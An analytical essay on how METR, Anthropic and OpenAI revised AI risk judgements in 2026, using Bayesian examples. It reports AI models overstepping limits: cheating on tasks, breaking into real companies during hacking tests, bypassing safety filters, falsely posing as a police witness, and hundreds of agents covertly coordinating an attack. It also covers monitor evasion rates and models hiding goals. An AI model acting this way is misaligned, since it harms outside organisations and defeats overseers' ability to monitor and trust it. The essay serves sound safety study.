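Both revisions make sense under Bayes' rule. Suppose Ruth thinks a company's checking is equally likely to be good, leaving hidden flaws in 5% of its experiments, or poor, leaving them in 25%. She therefore expects about 15% of the experiments to be flawed. If she picks one at random and finds a hidden flaw, the chance that the checking is poor rises from 50% to 83%, and she should expect flaws in about 22% of the others. She should raise her estimate by less if the company found the flaw itself and told her, since a careful company is more likely to do that. METR's "slightly" therefore seems about right.

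The flaw in SHADE-Arena had made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. Finding it was still a small reason to trust the reassuring results less, because other flaws might have made the model look safer than it was.

### Agreeing overall while unsure of a key claim

Anthropic built its case about Opus 4.6 on four general claims, and METR gave each its own agreement rating:

| Anthropic's claim | 11 February version | 3 March version |
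|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Agree | Agree |

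METR was uncertain for several reasons whether the model could hide its goals. It expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how that recognition affects behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison was rough, because the setup and the method of detecting cheating had both changed.

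The uncertainty affects more than one row of the table. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, the assessment might have missed a real problem. METR could still agree with Anthropic's claim about the assessment because, taken literally, the claim describes only what Anthropic found. Someone who counted the "agree" ratings would therefore overestimate how much METR trusted the alignment evidence.

METR could still accept the overall verdict because a catastrophe would require both dangerous goals and the ability to act on them despite the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of having dangerous goals, and that a model with such goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 100,000. If the alignment tests turn out to be worthless and the chance of dangerous goals is really 5%, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. The verdict would still be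 "very low" on the scale that Ruth's company uses, where that means under 1 in 10,000.

This works only if the estimate of what the model could do is sound. If a model with dangerous goals had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 in 2,000, and "very low" would be wrong. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of limits on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, since the main evidence was the staff survey. Some of METR's own early results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even without writing out its reasoning, and METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too.

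METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from outside the report. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument

METR relied even more on outside evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's case about automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from such research "very low". METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

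Anthropic's summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields, but its more detailed discussion made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. METR agreed with the weaker claim but was "uncertain" whether it was enough to consider the risk low, because AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction, and progress might speed up enormously without full automation. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was likely correct but wanted an explicit argument.

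METR added that, without outside evidence, it would probably have requested much more information, and would have rated some of the issues as critical if that information had not been good enough. An issue that would otherwise have invalidated the argument for the conclusion was rated only "significant" because METR had its own reasons to believe the conclusion. This could mislead readers, since the review lists no critical issues even though METR considered the report's evidence inadequate. A separate grade for how badly each issue damages the report's own argument would remove this confusion.

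METR's position can still be reasonable. The argument for it goes like this:

1. The verdict is about the risk from Opus 4.6, and the quality of Anthropic's report is a separate matter.
2. A poor argument for a claim is not in itself evidence that the claim is false.
3. Other evidence supports the claim.
4. METR did not choose that evidence in order to rescue the verdict.
5. The other evidence is strong enough without the report.

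The first premise is hard to dispute. The second repeats the distinction between undercutting and rebutting defeaters, but a thin case is still a slight hint that nothing better exists, because a company will normally publish its best evidence. In this instance Anthropic did have more, and privately gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, further capability results and examples of the model's mistakes. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to call the risk very low.

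For the third premise, METR cited its own evaluations and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science.

The fourth premise has better support than one might expect. METR routinely measures the length of tasks that different Claude models can complete, and it said it had not collected these measurements for the review. It had also used them against Anthropic in the February review of the sabotage report, citing them as one reason to think that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be very reassuring. The cheating runs came from the same measurements. METR would have had no reason to mention the cheating or the difference between the models if it had only wanted to defend a favourable verdict.

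The fifth premise is the weakest. In February METR itself called the results of these measurements "very uncertain", and it never published an estimate of how far they reduced the risk. METR found the outside evidence sufficient, but readers can't check how it weighed that evidence.

### Was METR just sticking to its first answer?

An outsider might suspect belief perseverance. METR reached the same verdict three times, and whenever it found a fault in one support for the verdict, it had another available, as the students in the experiments by Ross and colleagues probably did. METR also had a position to protect, because it began the automated-research review on 6 March, just two days after finishing its two reviews of the sabotage report, both of which called the risk from the same model very low.

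thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, made a related complaint about Anthropic. At several points in its August report, he wrote, the company more or less concedes his objections but "doesn't alter its conclusions". His target was the developer and not METR, but a suspicious reader could say much the same of a reviewer who lists five significant issues and then agrees.

METR's best reply would be that it could name support that remained, and that it said what it would have concluded without that support. Someone who is simply clinging to a verdict rarely volunteers that they would probably reject it on the evidence in front of them. METR also changed parts of its judgement, in both directions. The pilot review slightly lowered METR's confidence, and the revised sabotage report raised its agreement with one claim.

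This answers the charge that METR ignored the evidence against its verdict, but it doesn't rule out confirmation bias in METR's search for outside evidence. METR could have guarded against that bias by writing down, before it looked at outside evidence, which results would make it disagree. METR criticised Anthropic for making too few testable predictions about what Opus 4.6 could do, but its own reviews contain no such test for METR's verdict.

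Some of the evidence METR relied on arrived after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it can justify METR's verdict in April but can't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February. When nothing goes wrong after a release, a later reviewer may correctly agree that the risk was very low, even if the company took a gamble by releasing the model on weak evidence.

### How much do quiet weeks prove?

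Both METR and Anthropic treated the absence of incidents as evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model has the same chance of causing a major incident every week, independently of other weeks. If that chance were 31%, the model would still have a 5% chance of getting through eight weeks without an incident. Eight weeks without an incident therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the weekly chance is below about 31%, which is far above "very low". A year without an incident lowers that bound to about 5.6% a week. To show by this method alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, reviewers would need about 30,000 years without an incident.

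The likelihood ratio measures how strongly weeks without incidents favor the hypothesis that a model is harmless over the hypothesis that it is dangerous. The table compares a harmless model, which never causes an incident, with dangerous models that cause incidents at different rates.

| How often the dangerous model causes a noticed incident | Its chance of eight quiet weeks | Likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" |
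|---|---|---|
| Once in 3 weeks | 4% | 26 |
| Once in 10 weeks | 43% | 2.3 |
| Once in 100 weeks | 92% | 1.08 |
| Once in 100 years | 99.8% | 1.002 |

Eight weeks without trouble are strong evidence that a model doesn't cause trouble constantly, but they give Ruth almost no evidence about whether it might cause a catastrophe once in a century. Anthropic's reports were about catastrophes, and a claim about harm that rare needs other evidence.

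The argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* was better than a simple count of weeks without a catastrophe because it relied on the absence of warning signs. The company reasoned that if its earlier models had consistently pursued misaligned goals, people would probably have seen signs by now, given how widely they used those models. Warning signs should be much more common than catastrophes, so their absence is more informative. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not use this argument for every future model. It works only if the new model resembles an old one in training, the old one was not dramatically less capable, and people had a good view of what the old one was doing.

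Anthropic also acknowledged that the argument fails for a model that decides it can't risk getting caught and does nothing noticeable for many months. Every week with such a model would be quiet, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 however long people waited. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a current model would follow this strategy without earlier failures revealing it.

A careless model's warning signs go unnoticed if nobody is looking. If a dangerous model shows a warning sign once in 10 weeks but people notice only a tenth of the signs, they will notice one about every 100 weeks, and the likelihood ratio for eight quiet weeks falls from 2.3 to 1.08. METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered 10% of use, and recommended raising that to nearly 100%. Employees might still notice odd behaviour in the other 90%, but nobody knows how often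 they would.

Faults in the safeguards can also last a long time. Anthropic's February report listed filters meant to block help with biological weapons among the company's protections. The Next Web reported that between May 2025 and April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges.

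The absence of reports counted for more in METR's review of automated research than in its review of sabotage, because a model that sabotages its developer has a reason to hide it. If Opus 4.6 could do the work of a whole research field, many of its users would have had strong reasons to use that ability, and some would probably have boasted about it, though a company that had automated its research might prefer to keep quiet. Suppose such an ability had a 30% chance each month of leading to a credible public report. Three months without a report would then have a 34% chance, giving a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 against the ability. That is useful evidence, but far from enough by itself to establish a very low risk.

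In the pilot review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would mean more. By August 2026, Anthropic could no longer make that claim. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

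## How deeper access changed the estimate of AI-driven research speed

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in an August 2026 report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

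A factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that by the time the pace doubles, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build its successor sooner and that successor speeds up the next one even more. Each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe.

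### Two versions of the August report

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. But its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, so it had less evidence than in earlier reports.

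METR also read a private version of the report, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A public statement can be accurate and still understate the speedup. For example, if a company privately estimates 1.9 times and publishes "less than twice", many readers will imagine something like 1.3.

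METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the spring, METR had disputed only Anthropic's argument, but this time it doubted part of the conclusion.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, given in the system cards it publishes with new models, rose before METR reported. The estimate was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

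### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers did the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, code output, internal surveys and its own analyses of some of the questions. They also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up met with them often, collected data and commented on the analysis.

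Anthropic still withheld a few items as too sensitive, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

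| METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range when METR analysed the tests in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Result with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

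METR was confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing but not at a faster rate than before. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly helped them with their research and seldom contributed entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

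### What the index measures

The main analysis used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of several tests into one score, so reviewers can track progress over years when no single test would suit every model. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives a made-up example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the rate has doubled. Reviewers can't infer from that doubling how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will come out.

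The tests have answers that are easy to check, unlike much real work. METR listed this as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable at real research than it is. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released anything as detailed. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's useful output has doubled, but only weak evidence against METR's narrower claim about well-specified tasks.

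The unreleased models mattered because they were the newest. In an invented example, a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year. In April 2026 its best public model is 10 points above the October 2025 level, although the old pace would have added only 5. The company may have had a one-off jump of 5 points and otherwise kept its old pace, or it may now be gaining 20 points a year. Both explanations fit the April score, but by October 2026 the first predicts a total gain of 15 points and the second a gain of 20. An unreleased model from that month that scored 19 points above the October 2025 level would strongly favour the second.

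thezvi thought that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress stepped up once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. METR could also include three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR said its figure was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because it had data on new, unreleased models.

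Such a comparison is fair only if reviewers date old and new models in the same way. Suppose the company usually releases a model three months after training it. If reviewers date the older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, the newest will appear three months early. If the true rate stayed at 10 points a year, the latest year would then show a gain of 12.5 points, and progress would look 1.25 times as fast as before.

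The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers are included. That fits METR's explanation, but it would also fit if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors.

### How METR's researchers changed their minds

METR had not expected to find much acceleration. It reasoned that progress depends on ever more computing power and that each further improvement is harder to find, so some other input would have to grow by a remarkable amount for overall progress to speed up markedly (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the rate of progress had roughly doubled,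 though they remained very uncertain and some of the staff disagreed.

METR's staff had also disagreed before the project. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but all of his economic models implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He noted that others at METR disagreed. METR's November finding doesn't settle that disagreement, because Kwa was estimating one researcher's output, which can rise by more than a company's progress.

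METR's change of mind is more persuasive because it went against the team's expectations. Confirmation bias would have led the researchers to look for reasons why the test scores were misleading, and several such reasons were available.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't check the conclusion themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

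### New events, better access or a different method?

Some of the change between August and November came from new developments. Models 3 and 4 finished training after the August report's cut-off date, so Anthropic couldn't have counted them. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model also estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

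Better access explains METR's doubts about whether the July models had crossed the threshold. The fact was already fixed when Anthropic published its report, but METR could now question Anthropic's answer because it had the private version and the data behind it. Test scores from later models may also have helped by showing when the pace had changed. The data behind the report was not new to Anthropic. For the public, the step from 1.7 to 1.9 required both new events and access, because Anthropic had to train the extra models and then let METR count them.

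The choice of method could affect the estimate more than the change from 1.7 to 1.9, since METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a range nine times as wide. The August report and the November assessment also measured Anthropic's speed against different baselines. As Benzinga reported it, the August statement compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR compared current progress with past progress.

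As a rough calculation from METR's estimates, suppose progress has risen from 10 points a year to 19, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI then adds 7.2 points a year, and without it the company would be gaining 11.8. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the past but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's findings and still agree with the sentence "not yet twice as fast".

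### How much of the credit belongs to AI

The 80% is the least certain of METR's main figures, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Progress can also speed up because a new technique raises scores quickly, even if people do all the research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

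Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is under 50%. His argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, which is different from the compute for training finished models. In one model that he uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the company's computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute so that it can test all the new ideas, progress becomes twice as fast. Without extra compute, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the speed of progress.

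Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in this way. That is plausible, but the incentive alone doesn't show how much the compute grew. What counts as AI's contribution also depends on what the estimate is for. If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, someone worried about runaway progress might reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. But a regulator deciding whether to restrict research compute, as Tadepalli suggests regulators could, would want to count the contributions of AI and the extra compute separately.

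### Why a verdict can flip near the cut-off

When an estimate is close to a threshold, a small change in belief can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ruth must decide whether a company's progress has at least doubled. She represents her uncertainty as a bell curve around her best estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Ruth's best estimate | Chance that progress has at least doubled | Verdict by best estimate | Verdict if 95% confidence is required |
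|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% | Not reached | Cannot rule out |
| 1.7 | 23% | Not reached | Cannot rule out |
| 1.9 | 40% | Not reached | Cannot rule out |
| 2.1 | 60% | Reached | Cannot rule out |

Each step raises her estimate by 0.2, but only the last changes the verdict in the third column. A rise from 1.98 to 2.02 would also change it, although her probability would go only from 48% to 52%. If the threshold were four, none of these steps would change the verdict.

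The verdict in the last column is the same in every row. With this much uncertainty, Ruth could rule out the doubling only if her estimate were below about 1.34, and could conclude that it had been reached only if her estimate were above about 2.66. A company that had to rule out the doubling to avoid stronger safeguards would therefore need them in every row.

Anthropic's "not reached" and METR's "plausible" could therefore reflect nearly the same beliefs. Readers would learn more from the estimate and its range than from either label.

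The verdict can also depend on what the policy counts. If it counts only the acceleration that AI causes, then in the earlier example AI would have to add 10 points a year to double the old pace, but it adds only 7.2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her statement, which thezvi quotes, is stronger than METR's "plausible", but METR was writing about the July models and she had the October findings.

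### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes him one of the two people who decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

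He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. The analysis would be most useful if it gave separate findings for the July models and the current ones. If only the current models had crossed the threshold, the August verdict would have become outdated, but if the July models had crossed it too, the verdict would have been wrong when Anthropic published it.

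### How far outsiders should have moved

According to Mother Jones, some observers who had doubted warnings about runaway AI progress partly changed their minds in the weeks around the report. Another sceptic thought the report was "missing too much". thezvi made only minor changes to his forecasts, and argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who made large changes should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same thing.

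His complaint is fair for anyone who already trusted the companies. But an outsider who trusts METR more than Anthropic should revise her estimate much more in response to METR's report. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, and that Anthropic would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were not. Anthropic's statements should then raise her estimate only to 52%. If she thinks METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if there were one and 20% of the time if there were not, its report should raise her estimate from 52% to 81%.

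But METR worked from Anthropic's data and with Anthropic's staff, so it could have repeated some of the company's mistakes. If she thinks this makes METR 50% likely to report a large speed-up when there isn't one, its report should raise her probability only to 63%. The redacted evidence might have helped her choose between those two figures.

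## How real incidents changed earlier risk judgements

METR revised its view of Anthropic's research speed because it saw more of the company's data. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

### What an incident can refute

Most test results change one number in a safety case. If Heron takes over one practice network instead of none, Ruth raises her estimate of its hacking ability and leaves the rest of her reasoning unchanged.

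Suppose she learns instead that one practice network had a live connection to the internet, that Heron used it in April to break into a real company, and that nobody noticed until July. Her concern shifts from Heron's score to the assumptions made by the company that ran the tests. It had assumed that the tests were sealed, that staff would quickly notice anything strange, and that Heron would stick to its assigned targets. Other parts of the case depend on those assumptions. If staff can miss a break-in for three months, every argument that they would have seen trouble by now gets weaker, even for models that weren't involved.

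Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of failure. The Next Web describes an access path to some of Anthropic's models that stayed open for several weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A drill that timed the company's response would not have shown how long the path had been open.

### Four break-ins during tests

Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* describes how the first three cases came to light. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own hacking tests for similar incidents and found that Claude had gained access to three outside companies while trying to retrieve a secret piece of text from a practice network. The network should have been sealed, but a misunderstanding between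 Anthropic and Irregular, the security lab that had also tested OpenAI's models, left it open to the internet. Two of the three companies didn't know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

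Four cases in 481 million transcripts isn't a useful rate, because in most of those transcripts Claude had no attack to carry out or no way to reach a real target. Reviewers need to know how many runs gave Claude both an attack to carry out and a way to reach a real target, and in how many of those it went on to attack someone real. In a test, the number of such runs is known because people designed them, but after an incident reviewers have to reconstruct it.

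### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk changed as follows:

| Document | Date in 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low |
| Risk report on all models | August | Low |
| System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low |

The card for Claude Opus 5.5, later in September, also gave "low". In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, an earlier model with the same rating. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the fuller wording, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", so the risk had already risen within the old label. The summary of Fable 5's card mistakenly gave the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

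The ratings concern the same kind of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, defines it as misaligned actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Breaking into a company's systems would not normally qualify, so a "low" rating does not measure the chance of another break-in. A system card covers one new model's effect on the risk, while a risk report covers every model. But the August report covered Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, so the company had changed its verdict on a model it had already rated.

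Anthropic said it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The incidents were themselves new evidence about how far to trust those arguments, so it is misleading to conclude, as The Next Web did, that the company was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

An invented example shows how the two parts of Anthropic's explanation can be consistent. Ruth has an argument that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 50,000 a year. If the argument is unsound, she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000. She thinks there is a 2% chance that it is unsound, so her overall estimate is about 1 in 25,000, which her company calls "very low". An incident then exposes a kind of failure she hadn't considered, and she raises the 2% to 15%. Her overall estimate rises to about 1 in 6,000, which her company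 calls "low", even though she still thinks the argument is probably sound.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the August report.

The unchanged label in the September card does not show that a worrying ability had increased. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can act covertly without a monitor catching it. Anthropic kept the rating at "low", partly because it now uses a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview had evaded the older monitor 15% of the time. Mythos 5.1 evades the newer one 22% of the time when it acts without thinking first, and 13.9% when it thinks. The measured increase did not change Anthropic's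 verdict, but incidents did, even though they had probably not undermined the company's arguments.

### What Anthropic told Congress

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms quoted by thezvi, and noted that Anthropic had later walked the statement back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

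The original explanation was reasonable. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions falsely described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic said that Claude had not deliberately tried to get online. A person who agrees to attack a dummy target and hits a real one because somebody mixed up the addresses hasn't shown bad intentions.

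But some of the models realised that something was wrong. Straight Arrow News reported that, according to Anthropic, some then stopped while older ones carried on. The misconfiguration explains how the older models reached a real company, but not why they continued.

The letter also left out a third possibility, that a model has no hidden goals but prioritises finishing its task so strongly that it ignores limits on how it does so. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* interprets the August report in roughly this way, as claiming that the known misbehaviour comes from models trying to do their task well. This tendency is less alarming than a secret plan, but it is in the model, so fixing the network won't remove it.

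The letter was also in some tension with the August rating. If the break-ins had provided no evidence about its models' behaviour, Anthropic would have had much less reason to raise its estimate of misalignment risk.

### An observation that would separate the explanations

A model's behaviour is most informative once it has clear evidence that its target is real and off limits. In another invented example, Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron is reckless, meaning that it disregards such limits. She then learns that it broke into a real company while it believed it was in a simulation. A reckless model would do this 95% of the time and a careful one 90% of the time, so her estimate rises only to 10.5%. Suppose she learns instead that Heron worked out that the company was real and carried on. A reckless model would do that 60% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time, so her estimate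 should rise to 57%.

Researchers could repeat the tasks on a properly sealed network and plant clues of varying strength that the target is real. The configuration error would explain most of what happened if nearly every run stopped once the clues became unmistakable, but not if many runs continued. However, a model may suspect that it is being evaluated and assume the clues are part of the test. The transcripts of the real break-ins don't have quite the same problem, because the targets were real, but Claude had been told in its instructions that they weren't. Reviewers would need to judge from its written reasoning whether it had stopped believing those instructions.

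Reviewers can also look for similar behaviour where this faulty setup played no part, and there are some examples. The AISI incident happened in another organisation's tests. A different outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company said the model was trying to complete the user's task in those cases, not pursuing a goal of its own.

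In October, Ghaffary reported more cases in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have, bypassed restrictions on public data and exploited basic software flaws. One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than some earlier ones, with minimal real-world impact. However, an open network doesn't explain why a model would pretend to be a witness.

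The evidence as a whole suggests that a configuration error doesn't fully explain the incidents. It fits a tendency to overstep limits while pursuing a task better than it fits a hidden long-term goal, although a model that hid its goals well would leave little evidence of them. METR may provide a more detailed answer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. That investigation is separate from METR's November report on research speed, according to The Indian Express.

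### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI first explained the July attack as a model looking for answers to a demanding hacking test that OpenAI had set it. The model got onto the internet through a vulnerability in the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because solutions to the test were stored there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a more troubling account. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, although all of them were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

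The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only trying to get the answers, OpenAI could store the answers somewhere safer. But if they were trying to find out how the scoring worked, they might target any system containing that information.

The coordination also refutes the assumption that agents act independently, which is easy to make without noticing. Suppose a safety case is based on each agent having an independent 1% chance of joining an attack. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number of attackers is about 12, and the chance of anything close to 700 is practically zero. Raising the 1% wouldn't fix the argument, because agents that can talk to one another may all go wrong together. A monitor that checks one agent at a time might also miss a plan spread across hundreds of them.

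The attack happened during a test, so a safety case due only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied the company's risk assessments to externally deployed models, and only in some cases to internal ones. In September OpenAI said developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This changed when a developer has to justify itself, without changing the verdict on any particular model. The attack was probably not the only cause, since OpenAI was also dealing with Astra's hacking abilities in those weeks.

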